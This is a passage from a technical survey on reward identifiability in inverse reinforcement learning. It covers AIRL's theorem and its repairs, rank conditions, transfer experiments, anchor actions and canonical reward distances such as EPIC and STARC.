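Fu and colleagues suggest satisfying their condition by adding self-transitions to every state of an environment where the agent can reach any state from any other. Whether this repairs the theorem depends on what a self-transition is. Suppose it is an extra action that always leaves the agent in place. Step 3 then requires Φ(s) = E[Φ(s') | s, a] for every action. In a state where Φ is largest, the average of Φ over next states equals that maximum, so Φ has the same value in every possible next state. Since the agent can reach every state, repeating this argument shows that Φ is constant, even when other actions have random outcomes.

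Suppose instead that every existing action fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is. In the three-state example, both averages move halfway towards Φ(s) and stay equal, so the ambiguity remains. Cao and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that the original condition does not specify precisely what role the actions play and is too weak on some readings. Their replacement compares the average potential under different actions, which is what step 3 provides.

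### Versions of the theorem that hold

Gleave and Toyer keep the linking condition and restrict the theorem to deterministic dynamics. They prove that AIRL's g then equals the true state-only reward and h equals the soft value, each up to a constant. According to Kang, if h = V_soft + c, then g = r + (1−γ)c. If g is linear in independent features that cannot produce a constant reward, c must be zero and the weights are unique.

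Kang lists four restrictions behind this result and argues that the ambiguity can return if any one of them fails:

| Restriction | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The true reward and g are state-only | g can absorb any shaping term |
| Every action has a certain outcome | The score may not fit the advantage, and only average potentials have to agree |
| All states are linked, and each is a possible next state | h can shift by a different constant in each group of states |
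| Training reaches the exact optimum | The score reflects an unfinished contest between policy and discriminator |

These restrictions are sufficient for a flexible g, but a small feature span can make some of them unnecessary. The features "in B" and "switches" make the first unnecessary. On the two-colour grid, features for 2-by-2 blocks of cells make the third unnecessary.

Random outcomes also cause a second, separate problem, which the two rooms with a sticking door illustrate. Suppose attempts to switch rooms succeed eight times in ten, while staying always works. With a reward of 1 in B and γ = 0.9, the soft-optimal expert in room A tries to switch with probability 0.706. The ideal score, which is the advantage, would be log 0.706 = −0.35 after a failed attempt and log 0.294 = −1.23 after staying. But both moves start and end in A, so g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) gives them the same score.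 No choice of g and h can reproduce the advantage, so the optimum that the theory starts from does not exist for this form of score.

Kang discusses a 2024 variant of AIRL by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. With an accurate model, the resulting score can fit the advantage, but the split between g and h is still not unique, because a potential whose average is the same for every action can move between them.

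The fourth restriction is hard to check in practice. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching a global optimum. Fu and colleagues observed that a reward can lose the signals it gave to earlier policies, so the final reward is hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

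### The rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose to replace the linking condition with

rank(M − I) = n − 1

where I is the identity matrix and, as their derivation shows, M averages the transition probabilities over the expert's actions:

M(s, s') = Σ π(a | s) P(s' | s, a), summed over the actions a

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou proposed the same test, which the two-colour grid passes even though its colour reward stays undetermined. Their derivation starts from step 2 of the proof above. If b is the difference between the learned and true rewards, averaging over actions gives b = (γM − I)Φ. They then observe that the solutions of (γM − I)Φ = 0 approach constants as γ approaches 1 when the rank condition holds. But b is unknown and need not be zero, and any potential Φ satisfies the averaged equation for a suitable b.

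The three-state example also passes the test. With a true reward of 1 in state 2, the expert takes action a with probability 0.711 in every state, so every row of M is about (0.145, 0.711, 0.145). M − I then has rank 2, as required for three states. Yet the rewards (0, 1, 0) and (−5, 1, 5) produce the same policy.

The test can also reject an environment in which behaviour does determine the reward. Zhang and colleagues give this matrix as a case where the states are linked but AIRL must fail:

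| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

M − I has rank 1, so the test fails. Suppose the agent has three actions, which lead from state 2 with certainty to states 1, 2 and 3, and that it uses them equally often. The moves are deterministic and all states are linked, so its behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant, and this reward must be the same in all three states. Now suppose that all three actions in state 2 lead to a random state. A soft-optimal agent again uses them equally often and produces the same matrix, but its behaviour gives no information about the reward. The two environments share M, but behaviour determines the reward up to a constant only in the first, so no test that uses only M can be right for both.

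### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained agents on each reward. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other did only marginally better than random.

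This is the paper's most direct evidence about identification, because it compares the learned reward with the true one. The result also fits the corrected theory, because randomly drawn environments, unlike some grids, almost always satisfy Cao and colleagues' condition.

The next experiment used a simulated point that moves through a small maze to a goal. A wall forced the point to go round on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the point to the goal. State-action rewards favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked, and so did the policy learned by GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates the expert's behaviour without recovering a reward.

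In the hardest test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that ran forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn the body and crawl forwards on the hind legs. Its mean score over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for the transferred GAIL policy. GAN-GCL scored −44.8 with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one, but it had also imitated the intact ant poorly, so these scores are not evidence about shaping.

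Restricting the reward to states lowered scores when nothing changed between training and test. In the Half-Cheetah results in the previous section, the score was 891.9 without actions in the reward and 1,839.8 with them. Random behaviour almost certainly scored −988.4 there, not 988.4, since a robot that moves at random does not run forwards. On that reading, the state-only version still covered about two thirds of the distance from random behaviour to the expert. The drop was smaller on the intact ant, which scored 1,089.3 without actions in the reward and 1,238.6 with them.

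### Later transfer tests

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) learns a state-only reward by making the agent visit states as often as the expert does, without a separate function h. The claim that this method recovers the true reward up to a constant relies on Theorem 5.1, so it has the same gap for random outcomes.

They repeated the disabled-ant test with their own method and with a state-only version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The table compares the scores in the two papers:

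| Method | Fu and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | 130.3 |
| Maximum entropy, state-only | – | 145.5 |
| f-IRL | – | 141.1 |
| Transferred GAIL policy | −58.8 | −29.9 |

The first two rows match the earlier paper's scores to the last digit. Independent training runs are unlikely to match that closely, so Ni and colleagues probably copied the scores. Their GAIL score of −29.9 matches the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze, not for the ant. The table is therefore not a replication of AIRL. But it suggests that the separate function h is unnecessary for this test, because two state-only methods without it scored slightly higher than AIRL.

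When Ni and colleagues ran AIRL themselves, they replaced its policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds an entropy bonus. Even after extensive tuning, AIRL reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on three other robots. Zhang and colleagues also combined AIRL with SAC, but updated the policy several times for each discriminator update, and report imitation close to the expert's level. Such a large difference must come mainly from training, since the theory of identification is the same for both versions.

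Zhang and colleagues then ran five transfer tests with five random seeds each: three changes of maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. The best combination learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they used without an entropy bonus, and then trained the new policy with SAC. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward in all five tests. Rewards saved at six points late in training gave similar results, so the success did not depend on exactly when training stopped. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

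They attribute this failure to the entropy bonus, which in their theorem adds a term containing the expert's action probabilities to the learned reward. The theorem assumes that the expert maximises reward alone, while the learner models the expert as valuing entropy too. If the expert is soft-optimal, the same term appears in both Bellman equations and cancels, so the theorem's result depends on the learner having the wrong model of the expert. In the 16-state experiments, Fu and colleagues trained the policy with an entropy bonus and still recovered the true reward.

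### What a transfer score reveals about the weights

A high transfer score shows that the learned reward favours suitable behaviour in one new environment. Ambiguous directions that are harmless there do not affect the score. For the disabled ant, a reward that rises with forward speed would probably be enough, and many weight vectors give such a reward. The earlier test by Villin and colleagues was stricter because it recorded the worst loss over 1,000 new environments.

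A low score is also hard to interpret. The gap between 130.3 and 315.5 could come from errors in the learned reward, or the reward could be correct up to shaping but harder to optimise. The optimiser does affect the result. In most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same PPO-learned reward led to better policies when retraining used SAC.

The robot experiments also do not confirm the theorem's conditions. Fu and colleagues state that all their environments satisfy the linking condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated robots and Atari games do. A robot's motors change its speeds first and its positions mainly later, much like the vehicle whose position potential survived the state-only restriction. Some combinations of position and speed weights may therefore have almost no effect on the demonstrations, even if the dynamics formally satisfy the linking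 condition. A researcher could look for these combinations by fitting g from several starting points and checking whether the weights agree, and not only the policies.

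## Ways to settle the remaining weights

If the rank test shows an ambiguous direction, more demonstrations from the same setting do not help. A researcher can observe the demonstrator in a different setting, assume something about the reward, or adopt a rule that picks one of the weight vectors that fit the demonstrations. New observations and correct assumptions bring the estimate closer to the true weights, but a rule only ensures that everyone who follows it gets the same answer. We again assume that the process never ends, that γ is below 1 and that demonstrators are soft-optimal.

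### A second environment

Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the Q-function, which adds the reward for an action to the value of the states it leads to. We can infer differences in this sum from behaviour, but not how much of the sum comes from each part. Changing the dynamics or the discount factor changes the value of later states but not the immediate reward.

Suppose two settings have the same states and actions, and let D₁ and D₂ be their versions of the matrix D = γP − E. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

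D₁Φ₁ = D₂Φ₂

holds only for constant potentials, which means that the two shaping spaces share nothing except constant rewards.

**Theorem 2.** If two soft-optimal agents have the same reward r(s, a) and act in a value-distinguishing pair of settings, their policies together determine this reward up to a constant.

Any reward that fits the first agent differs from the true reward by some D₁Φ₁, and any reward that fits the second differs from it by some D₂Φ₂. For a reward that fits both agents, these differences are equal, so they are constant if the two shaping spaces share only constants. If the spaces also share a varying term, adding it to the reward changes neither agent's policy.

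Rolland and colleagues derived a rank test from the definition. With n states, the pair is value-distinguishing exactly when [D₁ D₂] has rank 2n − 1. They tested 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. Two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell also passed.

Some unrestricted reward always fits a single policy, but two policies can contradict each other. With n states and m actions, two policies contain 2n(m − 1) independent numbers, more than the nm − 1 in a reward known up to a constant. If no reward fits both, either the agents do not share a reward of the form r(s, a) or the model of their behaviour is wrong.

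### The same test for features

For a linear reward, a change of weights d stays invisible in both settings exactly when some potentials satisfy

F₁d = D₁Φ₁ and F₂d = D₂Φ₂

where F₁ and F₂ contain the feature values, averaged over next states under each setting's dynamics. The number of independent directions that survive is k + 2n minus the rank of the matrix with block rows [F₁ D₁ 0] and [F₂ 0 D₂]. Rolland and colleagues prove a test of this kind for features that ignore the next state, so that F₁ = F₂. The second setting only has to reveal the few directions that the first one left ambiguous, which is much easier than identifying an unrestricted reward.

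In the two rooms, the weights w₁ on "in B" and w₂ on "ends in B" affect behaviour only through the advantage of going to B. An observer can work out this advantage from how often the agent goes there:

| Setting | "Ends in B" stored as a table from the original rooms | "Ends in B" checks the actual next room |
|---|---|---|
| Original rooms, γ = 0.9 | 0.9w₁ + w₂ | 0.9w₁ + w₂ |
| Buttons swapped, γ = 0.9 | 0.9w₁ − w₂ | 0.9w₁ + w₂ |
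| Original rooms, γ = 0.5 | 0.5w₁ + w₂ | 0.5w₁ + w₂ |

If the program uses the stored table, swapping the buttons gives a second equation, which determines both weights. If the program checks the actual next room instead, the swap gives the same equation again. Changing the environment also adds no information about the weight of any other feature combination that equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on each move, so no collection of environments with the same discount factor can determine that weight.

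Theorem 2 therefore depends on the form it assumes for the reward. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 for arriving in B, and a researcher who assumes a fixed reward r(s, a) observes the agent before and after the swap. The rooms are a value-distinguishing pair and the assumed reward fits the data perfectly, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the weights are 1 for being in B and 0 for arriving there.

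### A second discount factor

A demonstrator with a different discount factor can reveal shaping terms that no change of environment can. In the table, agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 give two different equations even when the program checks the actual next room.

To see when this works in general, suppose a reward change is an expected shaping term under the same dynamics P for discount factors γ and γ', with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

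E[ γΦ₁(s') − γ'Φ₂(s') | s, a ] = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s)

Because the right-hand side does not depend on the action, γΦ₁ − γ'Φ₂ must have the same expected next value under every action. If only constants have this property, both potentials are constant, and so is any remaining shaping term. Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary when the reward is unrestricted. It is the same condition under which one demonstrator determines a state-only reward. On the two-colour grid, no number of demonstrators with different discount factors can determine the reward for colour.

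A second discount factor can distinguish rewards that the first cannot. In the quadratic cost example with dynamics s' = s + a, the rewards −s² − a² and −(s − 1)² − a² − 18a are indistinguishable at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the potential s gives the shaping term −0.5s + 0.5a. Adding 36 times this term to the second reward gives −(s + 8)² − a², up to a constant. An agent with γ = 0.5 would therefore settle at 0 under the first reward and at −8 under the second.

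The researcher has to know both discount factors and be sure that the demonstrators share a reward, which is doubtful if impatient people also want different things. An experimenter could instead use the same participants and vary the stated probability that the task will stop after each step, because a higher chance of stopping makes later rewards count for less. The discount factors also need to differ substantially. In the two-room example, subtracting one equation from the other gives (γ − γ')w₁. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the researcher divides by 0.01 to find w₁, which multiplies any error in the measured advantages by 100.

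### Settings that differ too little

Environments can also be too similar to help, even if they pass the rank test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a second environment to their two-state example of a sign-reversed reward. The agent earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, plus a small amount β if the agent takes action 0 in state 0.

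The pair passes the rank test for every β above zero. But if β is small, a reward of −1 in state 1 still fits both agents almost perfectly. Now put an agent with this reversed reward in an environment where action 0 keeps it in state 0, while every other choice leads to state 1 or keeps it there. It mostly stays in state 0 if it starts there, and loses 4.81 on average out of an optimal total of about 16, counting the entropy bonus. (The paper prints a slightly different third environment, but its figure of 4.81 matches this one.)

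Instead of a yes-or-no test, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the principal angles between the two shaping spaces, which generalise the angle between two lines. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The next one, θ, is positive exactly when the pair passes the rank test, and a small θ means that some varying shaping term in one space is almost a shaping term in the other. Suppose each demonstrator comes within ε̂ of the best possible return under the learned reward. The loss in any new environment is then at most

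ε̂ / ( C sin²(θ/2) )

where C does not depend on the angle. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound.

The constant C can be extremely small. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ), so the guarantee is useful only if ε̂ is tiny. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present this guarantee as a sufficient condition for the worst case, and their experiment supports the claim that the angle matters more than it supports the size of the bound. One demonstrator crossed a grid in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger wind increased the angle. The learned reward then came closer to the true one and worked better in a south wind and on a grid with relabelled actions. Villin and colleagues later used the same angles to control how much their ten training environments differed.

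### Predicting one new environment

A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with two demonstrations all give the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing a demonstrator there would rule out none of them. They express this condition as another comparison of ranks, so a researcher can check it before going to the new environment.

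They tested it on a windy grid with 400 states, where each state records a cell and the current wind direction. Part of the reward stays undetermined because the agent cannot influence the wind. Each demonstrator faced a different distribution of winds, and adding more than four demonstrators did not help. The learned reward still differed from the true one, but a policy trained on it under a new wind distribution was optimal. In the investment model, two firms with low productivity noise (0.02 and 0.04) were enough to predict a firm with a noise level of 0.6.

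A similar result covers discount factors. Demonstrators with two different discount factors are enough to predict behaviour under any third one if one action in the environment commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action gives the same probabilities of where the agent ends up. On a grid whose edges wrap around, all moves commute, since going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. Two discount factors are therefore enough to predict behaviour on a two-coloured grid of this kind, even though the reward for colour stays unknown.

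### An action whose reward is known

Econometricians often work with a single environment and rely on an anchor action in each state, meaning an action whose reward is known. Magnac and Thesmar proved that these known rewards are enough to determine all the others. Kang gives a short proof for soft-optimal agents, which also works when the known rewards are not zero.

Let aₛ be the anchor action in state s and g(s) its known reward. The formula for the soft-optimal policy, applied to this action, gives

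V_soft(s) = g(s) − log π(aₛ | s) + γE[ V_soft(s') | s, aₛ ]

The soft value is the only unknown in this equation, which has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives g(s) − log π(aₛ | s) at each step. The equation therefore has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Substituting that solution into Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy gives every other reward.

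To leave every anchor reward unchanged, a shaping potential Φ must satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s') | s, aₛ] in every state. Only the zero potential does, so even nonzero constant potentials are ruled out.

Suppose "stay" is the anchor in the two rooms, with a reward of 0 in A. The observed behaviour is the same in each row:

| Assumed reward for staying in B | Inferred reward for switching to B | Inferred reward for switching to A | Φ(B) of the added shaping term |
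|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true value) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 9 | −9 | 10 |

An error of 0.1 in an anchor reward changes the potential by 1. In general, an error in the anchor rewards can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ).

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". This is correct for an unrestricted reward in one environment, because every policy that gives each action positive probability has exactly one fitting reward in which the anchor earns zero. The choice does not affect predictions in that environment.

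The choice of remaining weights becomes a claim about the demonstrator when the answer depends on the potential, as it does under new dynamics. If the researcher sets the reward for staying to zero in both rooms and stores the result as a table, an agent trained on that table after the buttons are swapped will remain in A and collect 9 per step.

With a linear reward, the anchor can change the model's predictions even in the original environment. If the features are "in B" and "switches", setting the reward for staying in B to zero forces the weight on "in B" to zero. The model then predicts that the agent is equally likely to switch in both rooms, but the real agent switches with probability 0.711 in A and 0.289 in B.

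Sometimes the researcher knows the anchor reward. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the dollar cost of a new engine is part of the model. Because the model measures rewards relative to the randomness in choices, the researcher also needs to know how much a dollar matters on that scale.

With few features, knowing a reward in every state is usually unnecessary. If there are q ambiguous directions, q independent facts about the weights are enough, provided that every nonzero combination of the directions would violate at least one of them. In the two rooms, knowing that the agent gets nothing for arriving in B is enough. For a car that stays on its route, knowing the weight on speed would settle the weight on progress. Assuming that every feature is state-only likewise rules out directions in advance.

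### Few changes and few features

Even without knowing any particular reward or weight, a researcher may assume that the reward is simple. Shehab and colleagues study two such assumptions for rewards that can change at each step of a fixed-length episode. The first is that the reward rarely changes, which leads to the algorithm described earlier for finding the fewest possible changes. The second is that the rewards at all steps are weighted sums of a few features, which the learner does not know beforehand.

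They tested the first on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five reward changes at random times. The table shows how many changes the algorithm found and how well its intervals matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing averages 0.

| Demonstrated trajectories | Changes found | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
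| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data, more rewards fit within the margin of error, so the algorithm can find one with fewer changes than the true reward has. The preference for simplicity therefore biases the answer until the data are precise enough, which here took millions of trajectories on a 25-cell grid.

One way to look for few features is to place the reward at each step in a separate column of a matrix and seek a matrix of low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the singular values instead. In an experiment, the true reward had two features, one marking a home cell and the other a cell with water, with weights that drifted over time. Policies were then trained on the learned rewards in two changed grids and scored on how well they predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Scores closer to zero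 are better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with added walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward learned by assuming few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Unchanged policy from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Constant reward learned with the true features | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The assumption clearly helped with transfer, but it did not determine the weights. Any two independent combinations of "home" and "water" span the same rewards as the original features, but with different weights. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge this, and they aligned the learned features with the true ones before comparing the weights, which is impossible without access to the true features.

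When the engineer has already chosen the features, a similar preference for simplicity is to favour weight vectors with few nonzero entries. In the two rooms, (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) fit equally well, and each has one nonzero weight. The common penalty on the sum of absolute weights selects (0, 0.9) because 0.9 is less than 1, although the true weights are (1, 0). If the program recorded each step in B as 2 instead of 1, the same penalty would select the other answer.

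A Bayesian prior over the weights does not settle the remaining weights by itself. The likelihood is flat along an ambiguous direction, so conditional on the weight combinations that the data determine, the posterior along that direction equals the prior. A narrow posterior there reflects what the researcher believed beforehand, however many demonstrations they collected.

### Rules that pick one representative

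The simplest rule is to delete a feature. Without "ends in B", the remaining weight is unique. But if the true weights are (0.5, 0.45), the fitted weight on "in B" is 1, because it absorbs the effect of the deleted feature. Deletion improves the estimate only if there is a separate reason to think the deleted weight is zero.

Another rule keeps all the features and removes the component of the weights along each ambiguous direction. In the two rooms this gives weights of about (0.45, 0.50), the same weights that a very small penalty on squared length gives. This result also depends on the units. If the program records each step in B as 10, the rule returns weights equivalent to (0.99, 0.01) in the original units.

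Projecting the reward itself avoids this dependence on the units of individual features. Belomestny and colleagues define a canonical least-squares reward, which is the fitting reward with the smallest average square over the moves the expert makes in the long run. They start from log π(a | s) and subtract its projection onto the shaping space. In the two rooms, the result is:

| Move | True reward | Least-squares reward |
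|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.67 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −0.17 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.27 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | −0.22 |

Belomestny and colleagues prove that the rule's projection amplifies errors in the estimated policy by at most a logarithmic factor, so the estimate converges at a known rate. But it converges to the least-squares reward, not the true one, and they note that the method selects a representative without removing the ambiguity. Apart from a constant, the two rewards in the table differ by a shaping term with Φ(B) = 0.55. This difference is just large enough to send an agent to the wrong room after the buttons are swapped, and even unlimited data would not remove it.

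Canonical forms are most useful for comparing rewards. Suppose a researcher has learned a reward in a simulation and wants to know how close it is to the true one. Subtracting the two directly would count harmless shaping as error. EPIC, a distance that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, first replaces each reward r with

r(s, a, s') + E[ γr(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γr(S, A, S') ]

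where S, A and S' are independent random draws from fixed distributions of states and actions. A shaping term cancels out of this expression completely. With uniform draws in the two rooms, a reward of 1 for being in B and a reward of 0.9 for arriving there both become 0.45 for ending a step in B and −0.45 for ending it in A. EPIC then compares the results in a way that ignores scale.

STARC, a later family of distances by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, also removes differences that come from redistribution over next states. One of its canonical forms replaces each reward with the action's advantage under a fixed policy. If that policy always stays, the original reward in the two rooms becomes 0 for staying, 9 for switching to B and −9 for switching to A. The anchor method gives the same rewards when the researcher sets the reward for staying to zero. With either method, the researcher learns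 something about the true weights only if staying really is worth zero.

A small distance can show that a method works when the experimenter already knows the true reward. It provides no new evidence about a demonstrator whose reward nobody knows, because the original and shaped rewards have the same canonical form.

### Choosing a reward for its use

If several rewards fit the demonstrations and the researcher must choose one, the best choice may depend on how the reward will be used. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring the error each reward could cause in the intended application and choosing the one whose worst possible error is smallest.

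In one example, a driver who is late travels at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. The driver may always go that fast, or may keep to the limit when not late. Predicting 75 km/h for an ordinary day limits the worst error to 25 km/h. No reward that fits the observations gives this prediction, so the safest choice may be a reward that the observations rule out.

If the error measure behaves like an ordinary distance, the method can at best halve the worst error compared with picking an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations. For planning, the gain can be larger. A constant reward fits any optimal expert, but it makes every policy optimal, so an agent trained on it might do as badly as possible. A reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one avoids this risk in the same environment. A researcher with two applications may need a different reward for each, since the best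 choice for one can be poor for the other.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the idea on a simulated road where an agent meets balls, squares and triangles, with true weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much better the agent would do by always steering left than by always steering right. Using six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, their algorithm put the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. It then chose a reward that gave a difference of 0.2, near the middle of this range. The true difference was 0.39. The worst possible error fell from 1.64 to 0.82, as the theory predicts. But the range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy was better. The chosen weights of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.02 also overstated the value of squares almost fivefold.

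The method needs limits on the rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli restrict to values between 0 and 1. Without them, the weights can move any distance along an ambiguous direction, so the worst error is infinite for any application that depends on that direction. In the two rooms, requiring both weights to be nonnegative limits Φ(B) to values between 0 and 1. If the program uses the stored table, the advantage of going to B after the buttons are swapped could then range from 0.9 to −0.9. The weights (0.5, 0.45) minimize the worst error and make the agent indifferent between the rooms. A few demonstrations with the swapped buttons would settle the question.
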